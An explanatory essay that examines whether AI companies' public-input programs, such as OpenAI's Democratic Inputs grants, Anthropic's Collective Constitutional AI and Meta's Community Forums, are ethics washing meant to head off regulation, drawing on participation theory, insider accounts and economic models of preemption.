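# Do AI companies consult the public to avoid regulation? Ethics washing and the motives behind voluntary participation programs

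## What are company-run public-input programs, and what are they accused of?

In a public-input program, a company voluntarily runs or pays for an exercise in which members of the public say how its AI systems should behave or how society should govern them. People might vote on rules for a chatbot, rank its answers to contentious questions, or discuss a topic in small groups and then fill in a survey. Meta, the owner of Facebook, held its first consultation in 2022, on climate misinformation, and its first on AI in 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, started their programs in 2023. The companies choose the questions and have so far made the final decisions about what to do with the answers.

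Critics suspect that companies run these programs for publicity or, more seriously, to avoid binding regulation, meaning enforceable rules that a public authority makes and companies must follow. When OpenAI announced a permanent team for this work in January 2024, a VentureBeat reporter asked whether it was "more than a PR stunt" by a company that regulators were watching closely, but applauded the effort either way. Critics had already made the same complaint about corporate ethics boards and statements of principle. They called it ethics washing, which means using the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible while avoiding scrutiny or binding regulation.

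### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI

The program that made the idea widely known began on 25 May 2023 with OpenAI's call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI*. OpenAI's nonprofit parent offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would build and test a democratic way of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Each team had to try its method on at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code for anyone to use.

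OpenAI supplied sample questions, all about the behavior of models: whether an assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice, how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, and what an image generator should draw when someone asks only for "a CEO". OpenAI acknowledged that other matters, such as the economic impact of AI and the distribution of its benefits, could also go through a democratic process, but it left them out of the grants. It also told applicants that it cared less about the answers than about progress in the methods.

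OpenAI said it would make the studies freely available, but it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, "at least for now". It hoped they would yield tools that could inform later decisions more directly. It also said it viewed the work as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation of AI by governments". In the call, OpenAI asked applicants to guard against participation washing, which means presenting people's involvement as shared power when it gives them little or none. The call listed this among the things that can undermine a democratic process, along with manipulation by special interests and poorly informed participants. OpenAI therefore knew of the criticism before the program had any participants. The wording is consistent with either a sincere wish to avoid the fault or a prudent wish to answer the charge in advance.

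OpenAI's grant program drew nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked ten teams. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) summarizes the teams' experience. Many found that public views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, which could skew the results. One team, Collective Dialogues, found agreement even on divisive subjects. It produced guidelines for AI assistants, including on vaccine information, that each won more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike.

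OpenAI then went beyond its first promise by announcing a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in its models. It did not commit to adopting any particular result. In the team's later work, reported in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. Researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. After an internal review, the company adopted some changes and deferred or set aside others.

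### The programs at Anthropic and Meta

*Collective Constitutional AI* was a 2023 experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains its models partly using a "constitution", a list of principles that its own employees had compiled. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups participants by their opinions. The organizers removed statements they judged hateful, irrelevant or unworkable, kept those with enough support in both of the opinion groups that emerged, merged duplicates and reworded the rest for training. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own in concepts and values. Anthropic trained a small research model on it, which was as helpful as a matching model trained on the in-house constitution and showed less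 bias on one standard test. Anthropic also wrote a policy memo about the experiment.

Meta's Community Forums put more weight on discussion. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruit a representative sample in each country, give people briefing material, and have them talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator. Participants also question experts and answer the same survey before and after. The 2023 forum on generative AI involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and the 2024 forum involved 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta uses the findings to "inform" its products and policies. Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the company publishes the findings so that other companies, researchers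 and governments can benefit.

All three companies are still seeking public input in 2026, in different formats. The latest forum on Meta's list, updated in March, is the *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, held in November 2025 with 503 people in India and the United States. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part alongside Meta. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from March, OpenAI described itself as "investing in public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". Anthropic has moved to large surveys. In June it published the first wave of its Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that it plans to repeat regularly. A survey of that size reaches many more people than a forum, but respondents don't hear each other's reasons.

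### Where the programs stand on Arnstein's ladder

Public-input programs are usually judged against the scale in Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein was writing about American anti-poverty and urban renewal programs, in which officials had to involve poor residents and often did so in name only. She equated participation with power and ranked its forms by how much say people have over the outcome.

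Her ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, where officials set out to "educate" or "cure" people and do not let them take part. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein grouped as tokenism. Informing means telling people things. Consultation means asking for their opinions, typically through surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance that anyone will act on them. Placation lets people advise and gain some influence, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Real power starts with partnership, where citizens can negotiate, and increases through delegated power to citizen control.

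None of the three programs reaches the rung of partnership. OpenAI's grant program is consultation, because members of the public gave their views to teams whose results bound nobody. Meta's forums are better consultations, because people learn and argue before they answer, and they come closer to placation where a finding shapes a product. Collective Constitutional AI is harder to place, but it is placation. The public's principles steered the training of one research model, which is more than most consultations achieve, but the organizers edited the principles and Anthropic decided what would happen to Claude itself. The document that now guides Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is the company's own and is presented as a description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude.

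A newer scale, made for AI, leads to much the same conclusion. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) rate decisions from level 0, where a company decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system even controls when and how to consult. They put Meta's forums at level 1, where public input only informs the company, and describe Anthropic's experiment as arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. To reach level 2, Anthropic would have had to set in advance its criteria for editing, accepting or rejecting what the public produced. The researchers support such programs and want more of them, and two of them work at Meta.

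Arnstein's own examples of consultation show that an exercise on a low rung of her ladder can still be useful. In New Haven, Connecticut, an official asked a meeting of about 300 residents to raise their hands if they favored a health clinic, and called this participation in planning. In Denver, planners assumed that residents whose local shops overcharged them needed consumer education. The residents answered that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice and were often the only people in the neighborhood who would cash a welfare or salary check, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. The ladder measures power, not whether the people in charge are sincere. Arnstein noted that officials might hire poor people to co-opt them or to use their skills, "depending on their motives".

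Even a program on a low rung can help its organizer. Participation without power, Arnstein wrote, "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". A consultation serves as democratic cover when a company uses it to suggest that the public has approved its conduct or its policy position. *People Shaping AI*, the announcement of the 2025 forum's results by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, overstates the public's role. It describes an effort "putting everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents", but the companies gathered feedback and kept control of the decisions. Some people close to the programs have concluded that a company is the wrong host. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who advised OpenAI's grant program, calls in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national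 governments.

### Motive, use and effect

The accusation that companies consult the public to avoid regulation runs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One accusation is that companies start or continue these programs because they want to avoid binding regulation (the preemption motive). Evidence for this would come from internal memos, budgets and staff recollections. Timing would be less direct evidence, if programs began when bills were introduced and lapsed when the bills failed.

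Another accusation is that companies cite the programs when they argue over policy, whatever their reason for starting them. Testimony, letters to legislators and responses to government consultations are often public, and they can settle much of this question.

The claim about effect, that the programs weaken, delay or prevent laws, is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing what legislators did with what they would have done without the programs.

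Motive, use and effect can each occur without the other two. Suppose a company's engineers cannot agree on how their chatbot should discuss abortion, so they convene 500 people to help. A year later a lobbyist cites the panel's report at a hearing, but the legislature passes its chatbot bill anyway. That is use without motive or effect. Now suppose executives set up the panel to stop the bill but never mention it, and the bill passes. That is motive without use or effect. Finally, suppose the engineers only wanted help with the chatbot and no lobbyist cited the panel, but legislators read about it in a newspaper, decided that the industry was handling the issue, and dropped the bill. That is effect without motive or use.

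People often quote an argument that supports one claim about these programs as evidence for another. Ovadya and colleagues, making the business case for democratic processes, argue that in several critical areas these cost a company far less than "reactive compliance with regulation". This shows that supporters of the programs see the incentive and are willing to use it to persuade companies. It does not show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta acted on it, and the same paper calls government action "crucial". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique on the California Law Review's website, is about effect rather than motive. It argues that Anthropic's constitution is so thorough that it seems to resolve questions that should stay open for public deliberation. This harm would follow even if everyone at Anthropic meant well, but the passage only argues that such a document affects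 public debate and does not measure the effect.

Companies can also cite public input in support of more regulation, as Anthropic did when it published its 2026 survey. It reported that 71% of Americans want the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and presented the survey's findings alongside its own policy proposals, which include mandatory safety testing.

### Two meanings of "preemption"

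Arguments about AI law use the word "preemption" in two senses. Regulatory preemption is voluntary action by companies that prevents, delays or weakens a law. Federal preemption is the constitutional principle that a national law in the United States can override state laws on the same subject.

Suppose a state is about to pass a bill restricting what chatbots may say to children. If legislators shelve the bill because chatbot makers have set up a citizens' panel on the subject, that is regulatory preemption. If the state passes the bill and Congress then enacts a national law that voids it, that is federal preemption. Regulatory preemption may leave no law at all, while federal preemption replaces the state law with a national one that may be stricter or looser.

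Asking Congress to override state AI laws and consulting the public can serve the same end, and one company may well want to do both. But the request to Congress is a public position on which government should make the rules. It does not by itself show why the company asked a thousand people how its chatbot should behave.

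## What does "ethics washing" mean, and does it cover public participation?

Some writers use "ethics washing" to mean that a company publishes principles or appoints an ethics board to look better than it is. Others mean that it does so to keep governments from passing laws. Recent summaries often mention only reputation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the label where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) includes both aims. A company could try to improve its reputation without having any law in mind, so only the second meaning bears on whether companies act to preempt regulation.

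### Ethics in place of law

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) was an early complaint that ethics was taking the place of law. It credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner argues that policymakers agreed something must be done about technology but not what, and ethics gave them an "easy" or "soft" option. In such a world, he writes, ethics "is the new 'industry self-regulation'". He blames governments "unable or unwilling" to regulate at least as much as the companies that benefit.

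Wagner's corporate example is DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On a conference panel, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She took no responsibility for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead. Wagner cites published research on the scandal, but his evidence for the attitude is one speaker on one panel. The anecdote shows someone using ethics to change the subject from a breach of existing law. Wagner doesn't claim that DeepMind hired an ethics team to prevent a new law, and the anecdote isn't evidence that it did.

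Wagner's other example is a public body, the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for implementing those rights. He argued that treating them as ethical guidance turned them into "potential fundamental rights" that nobody could claim in court. The Commission did threaten stricter rules, but did not say what would trigger them.

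The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) gives these complaints separate names in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*. He uses "ethics bluewashing" for misleading claims or superficial measures that make a company look more ethical than it is, and "ethics lobbying" for using digital ethics to delay, change, replace or avoid "good and necessary legislation" or its enforcement.

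Ethics lobbying is the closest match in this literature to the preemption motive, but Floridi's definition applies only when the law is good and necessary. A company that set up an ethics board to stop a badly drafted bill would have the preemption motive but would not be engaged in ethics lobbying as he defines it. The definition also covers a company that starts an ethics program for some other reason and later exploits it to avoid a good and necessary law.

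Floridi wrote that private actors sometimes engage in ethics lobbying, or "are at least suspected to", but he named no company that had. He considered the objection that ethics lobbying is a poor strategy because legislation eventually catches up, and replied that the delay does damage in the meantime. He thought even the suspicion of ethics lobbying does damage, because it discredits self-regulation, which he valued as a complement to law.

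### What insiders saw

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told university leaders in 2019 that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" policymaking and regulation, Times Higher Education reported. He had just spent nine months on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines.

Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members of the group for *No red lines*. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", or what nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document, and the final version contained neither "red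 lines" nor "non-negotiable". Industry, including lobbying associations, held 26 of the 52 seats, while four members were ethicists. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC backed up Metzinger's account and named the head of the lobby group DigitalEurope as a leading opponent of the red lines. The lobbyist declined to comment.

Two witnesses and a comparison of earlier and later versions of the text make a good case that industry weakened the guidelines. Metzinger goes further and infers a plan to delay legislation. He has some support, because the group was also supposed to advise on regulation and suspended that discussion in November 2018. But it did so because it feared finishing the guidelines late, and Klöver and Fanta report only that the pause suited DigitalEurope, not that DigitalEurope asked for it. Industry also wasn't behind every cut, since a section on the long-term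 risks of AI was removed after two academics, one of them Floridi, threatened to leave the group.

Metzinger gave more than one account of the motive. In an op-ed, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted in *Expert commentary*, he described the ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy", which is an accusation about building markets. In the same piece he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. The EU's AI Act of 2024 later banned social scoring, one of the practices on Metzinger's list. If companies were trying to delay regulation, they gained some time but did not prevent it.

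Rodrigo Ochigame's article in The Intercept, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), draws on documents and on 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame argues that talk of ethical AI was part of a Silicon Valley strategy to avoid "legally enforceable restrictions" on controversial technologies. Much of the effort went into funding research. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored a prominent academic conference on fairness in algorithms. Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics center in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million program with the US National Science Foundation.

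Ochigame also explained what companies stood to gain. A government can leave a technology alone, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict and even ban it. According to Ochigame, companies will accept either of the first two outcomes but fight the third. While San Francisco and other cities banned facial recognition, Microsoft was lobbying, most notably in Washington state, for less restrictive laws that would require tests for bias. So a company that asks for regulation may still be trying to prevent a stricter kind.

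The article's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 and which academic and nonprofit groups later joined. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to help with a statement about a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. The staff saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether because of their own research, and they objected that the draft treated the matter as a technical problem that better data could solve. Ito complained privately to a hedge fund chairman that members of the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say".

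These emails show an industry-founded ethics body trying to influence a law, but they don't show companies protecting their own products, since, as Ochigame acknowledged, none of the Partnership's major firms sold such tools. The most revealing exchange about motive was between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. In January 2019 they discussed how AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though both said they had started with nobler intentions. Ito wrote that the Partnership was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". Both men had reason to remember their own motives favorably, but if they were right, the Partnership came to serve a purpose that its co-chair had not intended.

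Ochigame's article divided people in the field. According to Green, some thought it oversimplified a broad movement that included many critics of the industry, while the internet scholar Safiya Noble called it "All the way correct".

### What people said at ethics workshops

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. They reported that at ethics events and workshops in Silicon Valley, it was "a routine experience" to hear ethics framed as self-regulation "necessary to stave off increased governmental regulation". Green quotes this sentence to support the charge of ethics washing, and suggests that the vagueness of tech ethics may be deliberate.

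Of these early texts, this sentence comes closest to showing company employees stating the preemption motive themselves, and it is credible because the researchers heard the argument firsthand. But they mention it only in passing, without counting how often they heard it or naming the speakers or their companies. The remark is also ambiguous, because an employee who sincerely wants a budget for ethics reviews may tell executives that the reviews will keep regulators away, knowing that executives listen to that argument. Some of the interviews fit this reading. One person said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money", and a research leader said that colleagues would ignore any ethics process that added no value, "because they don't have to".

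Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Metcalf and colleagues trace that pressure largely to scandals, such as the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. A company under that kind of pressure wants to calm its users and employees as well as legislators. The researchers saw "no reason to doubt" that people inside the companies were trying to do good work, and attributed the problem to what companies reward.

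### How the charge moved to participation

Criticism of hollow participation predates criticism of ethics washing. Arnstein published her ladder of citizen participation in 1969, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys and one-off consultations about AI on its tokenistic rungs. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned against "participation-washing" in machine learning in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), when researchers in the field were calling for more democratic and participatory systems.

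Sloane and colleagues distinguished three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people improve a system by using it or labeling its data, often without pay or even knowing it. For example, someone who solves a puzzle to prove that they are human may be training an image classifier. In participation as consultation, designers ask various groups for their views during short projects and then move on. In participation as justice, designers and the people affected form long-term partnerships based on trust and mutual benefit, which the researchers thought hard to achieve inside a company. Public-input programs are mostly consultation, but they also involve some participation as work when a company trains a model on the answers.

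Sloane and colleagues objected to extraction, meaning that companies take value from people and give little back, and to co-optation, in which a company adopts the language of justice without the practice. They did not include avoiding regulation in this charge. The closest they came was noting that designers have used participatory methods when they expected the public to resist a product, and that international development agencies did the same to overcome local opposition. In both cases the aim was to win over the public, not lawmakers. Where the paper does mention a legal requirement, the law itself created a reason for empty participation. Once cities began to require participation workshops before approving building projects, experts could hold the workshops and ignore what residents told them.

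Later writers connected the two charges. Corsi, Melis and colleagues, in *From inclusion to illusion* (2025), call participatory washing "a specific form of digital ethicswashing". They reason that companies already use ethics to build trust in their brands, that involving the public sounds ethical, and that most participation in AI gives people little power. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave case studies to future work. Nadia Nadesan made the reverse connection in Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* (2024). She suggested that ethics principles and public registers of government algorithms might themselves be participation washing, even though principles can be written without involving the public.

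In *Beyond the Façade*, Van Geuns (2025) made the broadest accusation, that companies, nonprofits and governments use ethics boards, roundtables and public forums as "a buffer against accountability" and keep full control of the outcome. He described a recognizable pattern, in which a company funds an advisory council and then decides whether to listen to it, but he named no company and documented no case. The writers who extended the charge from ethics to participation mostly assumed that companies wanted to avoid regulation. None of them produced evidence about a public consultation comparable to Ochigame's emails.

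### The remedy under suspicion

Extending the charge of ethics washing to public participation is awkward for the critics, because they had proposed participation as a remedy. Wagner listed six criteria for telling serious ethics from the superficial kind. The first was "External Participation", which called for early and regular engagement with everyone affected. Pachl likewise complained that the EU expert group had too many people from industry and too few from outside it.

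Some older efforts at self-regulation kept the public out. Green recalls that in the 1970s biologists, alarmed by calls for more public participation in decisions about genetic engineering, organized a conference at Asilomar in California. They left the most controversial uses off the agenda and recast the rest as technical questions that only biologists could answer. By comparison, a company that asks a thousand members of the public how its chatbot should behave makes a real concession, because it admits that the question isn't only for experts.

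The arrangement Wagner criticized included consultation. The Commission's statement, which he analyzed line by line, promised that the guidelines would follow "a large consultation of stakeholders". His criticism is consistent with his conditions, since a single exercise is not "early and regular engagement", and participation was only one of the six.

### Codes and consultations compared

Suspicion of ethics codes should carry over to consultations only to the extent that the two are alike. One difference is that a company knows what its code of ethics says before publishing it, but cannot be sure what people will say in a consultation and may not like the answer.

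In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the public's constitution emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than the company's own did. Gilad Abiri, a critic of corporate self-governance, used this result to criticize the company in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. He argued that Anthropic had shown that public input was feasible and led to a different constitution, and then published a constitution in 2026 that did not mention the experiment. Abiri did not think Anthropic was acting in bad faith, but he concluded that public institutions should have the authority to govern AI.

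Critics can also quote a company's ethics code against it. Green points out that Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms, then invested in a company whose technology supported military surveillance in the West Bank. But breaking a code shows only that a company is inconsistent, whereas a consultation can show that the public wants something the company has not offered.

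The contrast is weaker for ethics as a whole than for codes, because ethics staff also produce unwelcome findings. Google objected to a paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, and in Green's account it fired them. In one respect a public panel is less trouble for a company than an ethics team, because panel members have no continuing position there from which to object if it ignores them.

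A company can also limit how much the public's answers can surprise it by choosing which questions to ask. Corsi and colleagues describe a child welfare project in which caregivers and child protection workers gave their views on a predictive tool, but nobody revisited the assumption that the agency would use one. In another project, Pittsburgh residents helped shape an algorithm for distributing public resources, but could only choose among options the researchers had set. Participants in both projects could dispute details but had no way to reject the system.

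Even when people reject a system, the official record may leave out their objection. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analyzed 22 documents on three American public-sector cases: a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, police surveillance in Detroit and a surveillance ordinance in Oakland. They found that institutions tend to record what they can count or code, such as attendance and themes in the feedback, and leave out refusals and calls not to deploy a system at all. In Detroit, the process was fully documented but changed nothing. Residents did somewhat better in Oakland, where an ordinance gave them a formal say over what surveillance technology the city bought, although organizers immediately recognized its exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole.

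Pandey and Saxena argue that this filtering happens whether or not anyone acts in bad faith. Their cases are all public agencies, so the finding applies to companies only by analogy, but the analogy is reasonable. Anthropic's organizers, for example, removed statements they judged unworkable before training a model on the rest. They may have had good technical reasons, but the result still could not have reflected the view of a participant who wanted the company to stop training models.

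A company trying to avoid regulation would be most embarrassed if the public answered "don't release this" or "pass a law". A consultation on how a chatbot should discuss religion is unlikely to produce either answer, however honestly the company runs it. Even a surprising result would do the company little harm, so such a consultation carries hardly more political risk than an ethics code. The risk is real when a company asks about regulation itself and publishes the answer, as Anthropic did with its 2026 survey. However, Anthropic was also calling for mandatory safety testing at the time, so public support for government involvement was not obviously bad news for it.

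A favorable result is also more valuable to a company because the public could have disagreed. When a representative sample of the public endorses a company's approach after two days of discussion, the company can tell legislators that people other than its own employees have examined the approach and approved it. It can't say that about a code of ethics it wrote itself, so a company that did want to head off a law would have more reason to run a consultation, provided it could keep the riskiest questions off the agenda.

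## How could a public consultation help a company avoid a law?

Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people do it only if they expect the law to be worth the effort. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) builds an economic model of regulatory preemption on this fact. In the model, consumers must organize to win a law, but companies act first. They voluntarily improve their conduct just enough that consumers would gain too little from a law to justify organizing.

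### Doing just enough

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a scale runs from 0, the current rules, to 100, a strict law. Each point is worth $1 million to the public and costs the industry $1 million. A campaign for the strict law costs the public $80 million and is certain to succeed. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up $20 million better off. If companies voluntarily move to 20, the law would add only another $80 million in benefits, which is what the campaign costs. The public then no longer has a reason to campaign, and the companies have spent $20 million instead of $100 million.

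More generally, suppose a campaign costs C and succeeds with probability p, the strict law lies at L, and each point on the line is worth v to the public. Once companies have voluntarily moved to s, a campaign is worthwhile only if p × v × (L − s) is greater than C. Companies can therefore stop at s = L − C/(p × v), which in the illustration is 100 − 80 = 20. If campaigns become cheaper or more likely to succeed, companies have to do more. If a campaign would cost more than the expected value of the whole law, companies face no threat and do nothing.

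The model therefore predicts more voluntary action where the threat of a law is greater. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. Companies cut their releases more when membership rose. This is evidence that companies respond to political pressure, though their customers and employees may also want them to be cleaner in places where many people join such groups. The study doesn't show that the cuts prevented any law.

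Some companies may simply have been preparing for a law they thought was coming. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) cites an earlier study of American laws on appliance efficiency and air pollution. Companies had gone beyond the existing rules before Congress tightened them, but the researchers found it hard to tell whether the companies were trying to influence the new standards or anticipating them.

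Preemption does not have to hurt the public. In the illustration, people gain $20 million either way, while the companies save $80 million. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, once the savings on political campaigns are counted. The reason, as Lyon explained in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine Regulation, is that activists can still campaign with the resources they saved if the voluntary step turns out to be too small.

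This reassuring result depends on people knowing what the voluntary step is worth, and on companies not reversing it once the threat has passed. A consultation fits the first condition awkwardly, because a factory that cuts its emissions has moved along the line, but a company that asks 1,000 people about its chatbot hasn't moved until it changes something in response. People who understand this will campaign anyway, but those who overrate the program may not. If they believe it has moved the industry to 20 when it has moved it only to 2, they don't campaign, and they gain $2 million instead of $20 million.

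### A small effect can pay for a program

A company can profit from a consultation even if it only slightly lowers the chance of a law. Suppose a law would cost a company $500 million and a public-input program costs $1 million, the total of OpenAI's ten original grants. The program pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the law by 0.2 percentage points, say from 30% to 29.8%, because 0.2% of $500 million is $1 million.

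Studies of lobbying suggest that such small effects can matter. Kang (2015) examined 538 energy policies that came before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. Kang still estimated average returns of 137–152% on the money spent, because the policies were worth so much. They were worth more than $400 billion in total to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying.

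Opponents of a single bill can have a much larger effect. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chances of becoming law by 13 percentage points overall. Both studies are about lobbying on particular policies, though, and a consultation on how a chatbot should discuss religion may have no effect on any bill.

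Public-input programs cost so little that almost any of them could plausibly be an attempt to preempt a law, so the low cost is weak evidence of that motive. The same calculation would justify sponsoring a museum or endowing a scholarship if either made legislators slightly friendlier, and it would apply equally to a program that engineers started because they wanted help with their chatbot. The low cost does answer the objection that no sensible company would go to so much trouble to influence a law. But it can't show that executives expected the program to have that influence, and they would have had reason to worry that it would make the law more likely. If the program raised the chance of the law by 0.2 percentage points, the company would lose an expected $1 million on top of what it spent on the program.

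### What a consultation offers that other voluntary programs may not

A consultation could discourage a campaign for a law by making the law seem less necessary, or by making the campaign harder to organize or less likely to succeed.

The simplest way is to make the problem look partly solved. Lyon argues that coordinated self-regulation by an industry can persuade politicians and the public that the most urgent problems are over and that they should turn to something else. Malhotra (2019) gives the example of stock market "circuit breakers", which halt trading in a crash and may keep governments from taxing or banning high-frequency trading. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which modest voluntary programs reduced support for strict environmental laws. A consultation is less concrete than circuit breakers, but it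 suggests that someone is working on the problem, which may be enough for a busy legislator to move on to other issues.

A consultation could also help a company gain access to officials. Werner (2015) argued in *Gaining Access by Doing Good* that policymakers use a company's reputation for social responsibility as a shortcut when deciding whom to hear. A report on what the public thinks also gives a company a reason to request a meeting without asking for a favor. The gain is probably small for OpenAI or Meta, because officials would meet with them anyway. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, an expert at a technical research organization said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub.

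Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and think tanks about how the AI industry influences American policy. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, making it the most common answer. A think tank expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers to shape which AI harms they see as most important. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images drew attention away from military, police and surveillance uses.

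Whoever runs a consultation also sets its agenda. If a company asks only how chatbots should talk to people, its report will cover only that, and a legislator who reads it may come to think of AI policy in those terms. This could happen without any intent to mislead, since a company naturally asks about the product it is building.

If the results are favorable, they may also let the company claim to speak for the public. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 signs of corporate influence in a set of 100 articles published around four AI policy events. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. Legislators can discount this argument as self-interested when a company makes it, but less easily if a panel of citizens has backed flexible standards.

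Finally, a consultation could draw in critics or divide them. A company needs experts in public participation to run one, and they are also the people best placed to campaign for a law that would give the public real power. While they advise the company, they have less time to campaign and perhaps less desire to. Other activists may refuse to take part and then quarrel with those who did. In terms of the model, both effects make the campaign harder to organize.

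Company money is already common in the research that informs AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken funding from big technology companies or worked for them. But companies don't need to change anyone's mind, since they can support people who already agree with them, as a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues. Taking part in a company's program doesn't always silence people. Landemore advised OpenAI's grant program and later called for a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies.

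These channels are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from lobbying, research funding and other voluntary programs, so it applies to consultations only by analogy. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, although many were concerned about its influence.

### How a program can make a law more likely

A company's voluntary action can lead to stricter rules, which the company may want. In Denicolò's model, two competing companies know how much a cleaner technology costs, but a well-meaning government doesn't. One company can use the technology more cheaply than the other. If the technology is affordable, this more efficient company adopts it before any law requires it. The government infers that compliance is cheap and makes the technology compulsory. Both companies' costs rise, but the rival's rise more,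 and the efficient company takes some of its sales.

The efficient company can gain a lot from the law. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, if the most anyone would pay for the product is $1, compliance can add 12.5 cents per unit to the efficient company's costs and 37.5 cents to its rival's. The formulas then imply that the law raises the efficient company's profit by about 27% and cuts its rival's by about 86%.

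This strategy works only if the efficient company would profit from the law despite its own higher costs, and cares enough about future profits to pay for moving early. It also requires a government that wants the law only if compliance is cheap, and doubts that it is until the company acts. The signal can mislead the government, because a company that cares enough about future profits may adopt the technology even when it is expensive. The government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

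Denicolò thinks the model may explain why Arco, an oil company, supported California's strict gasoline standards of 1992 when the industry association opposed them. Arco had already developed a cleaner gasoline. DuPont is another example. In 1988, it volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999, after new evidence that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Lyon says that many people credited this decision with motivating the tighter international limits of 1990, and that DuPont gained most from those limits because it led in making the substitutes.

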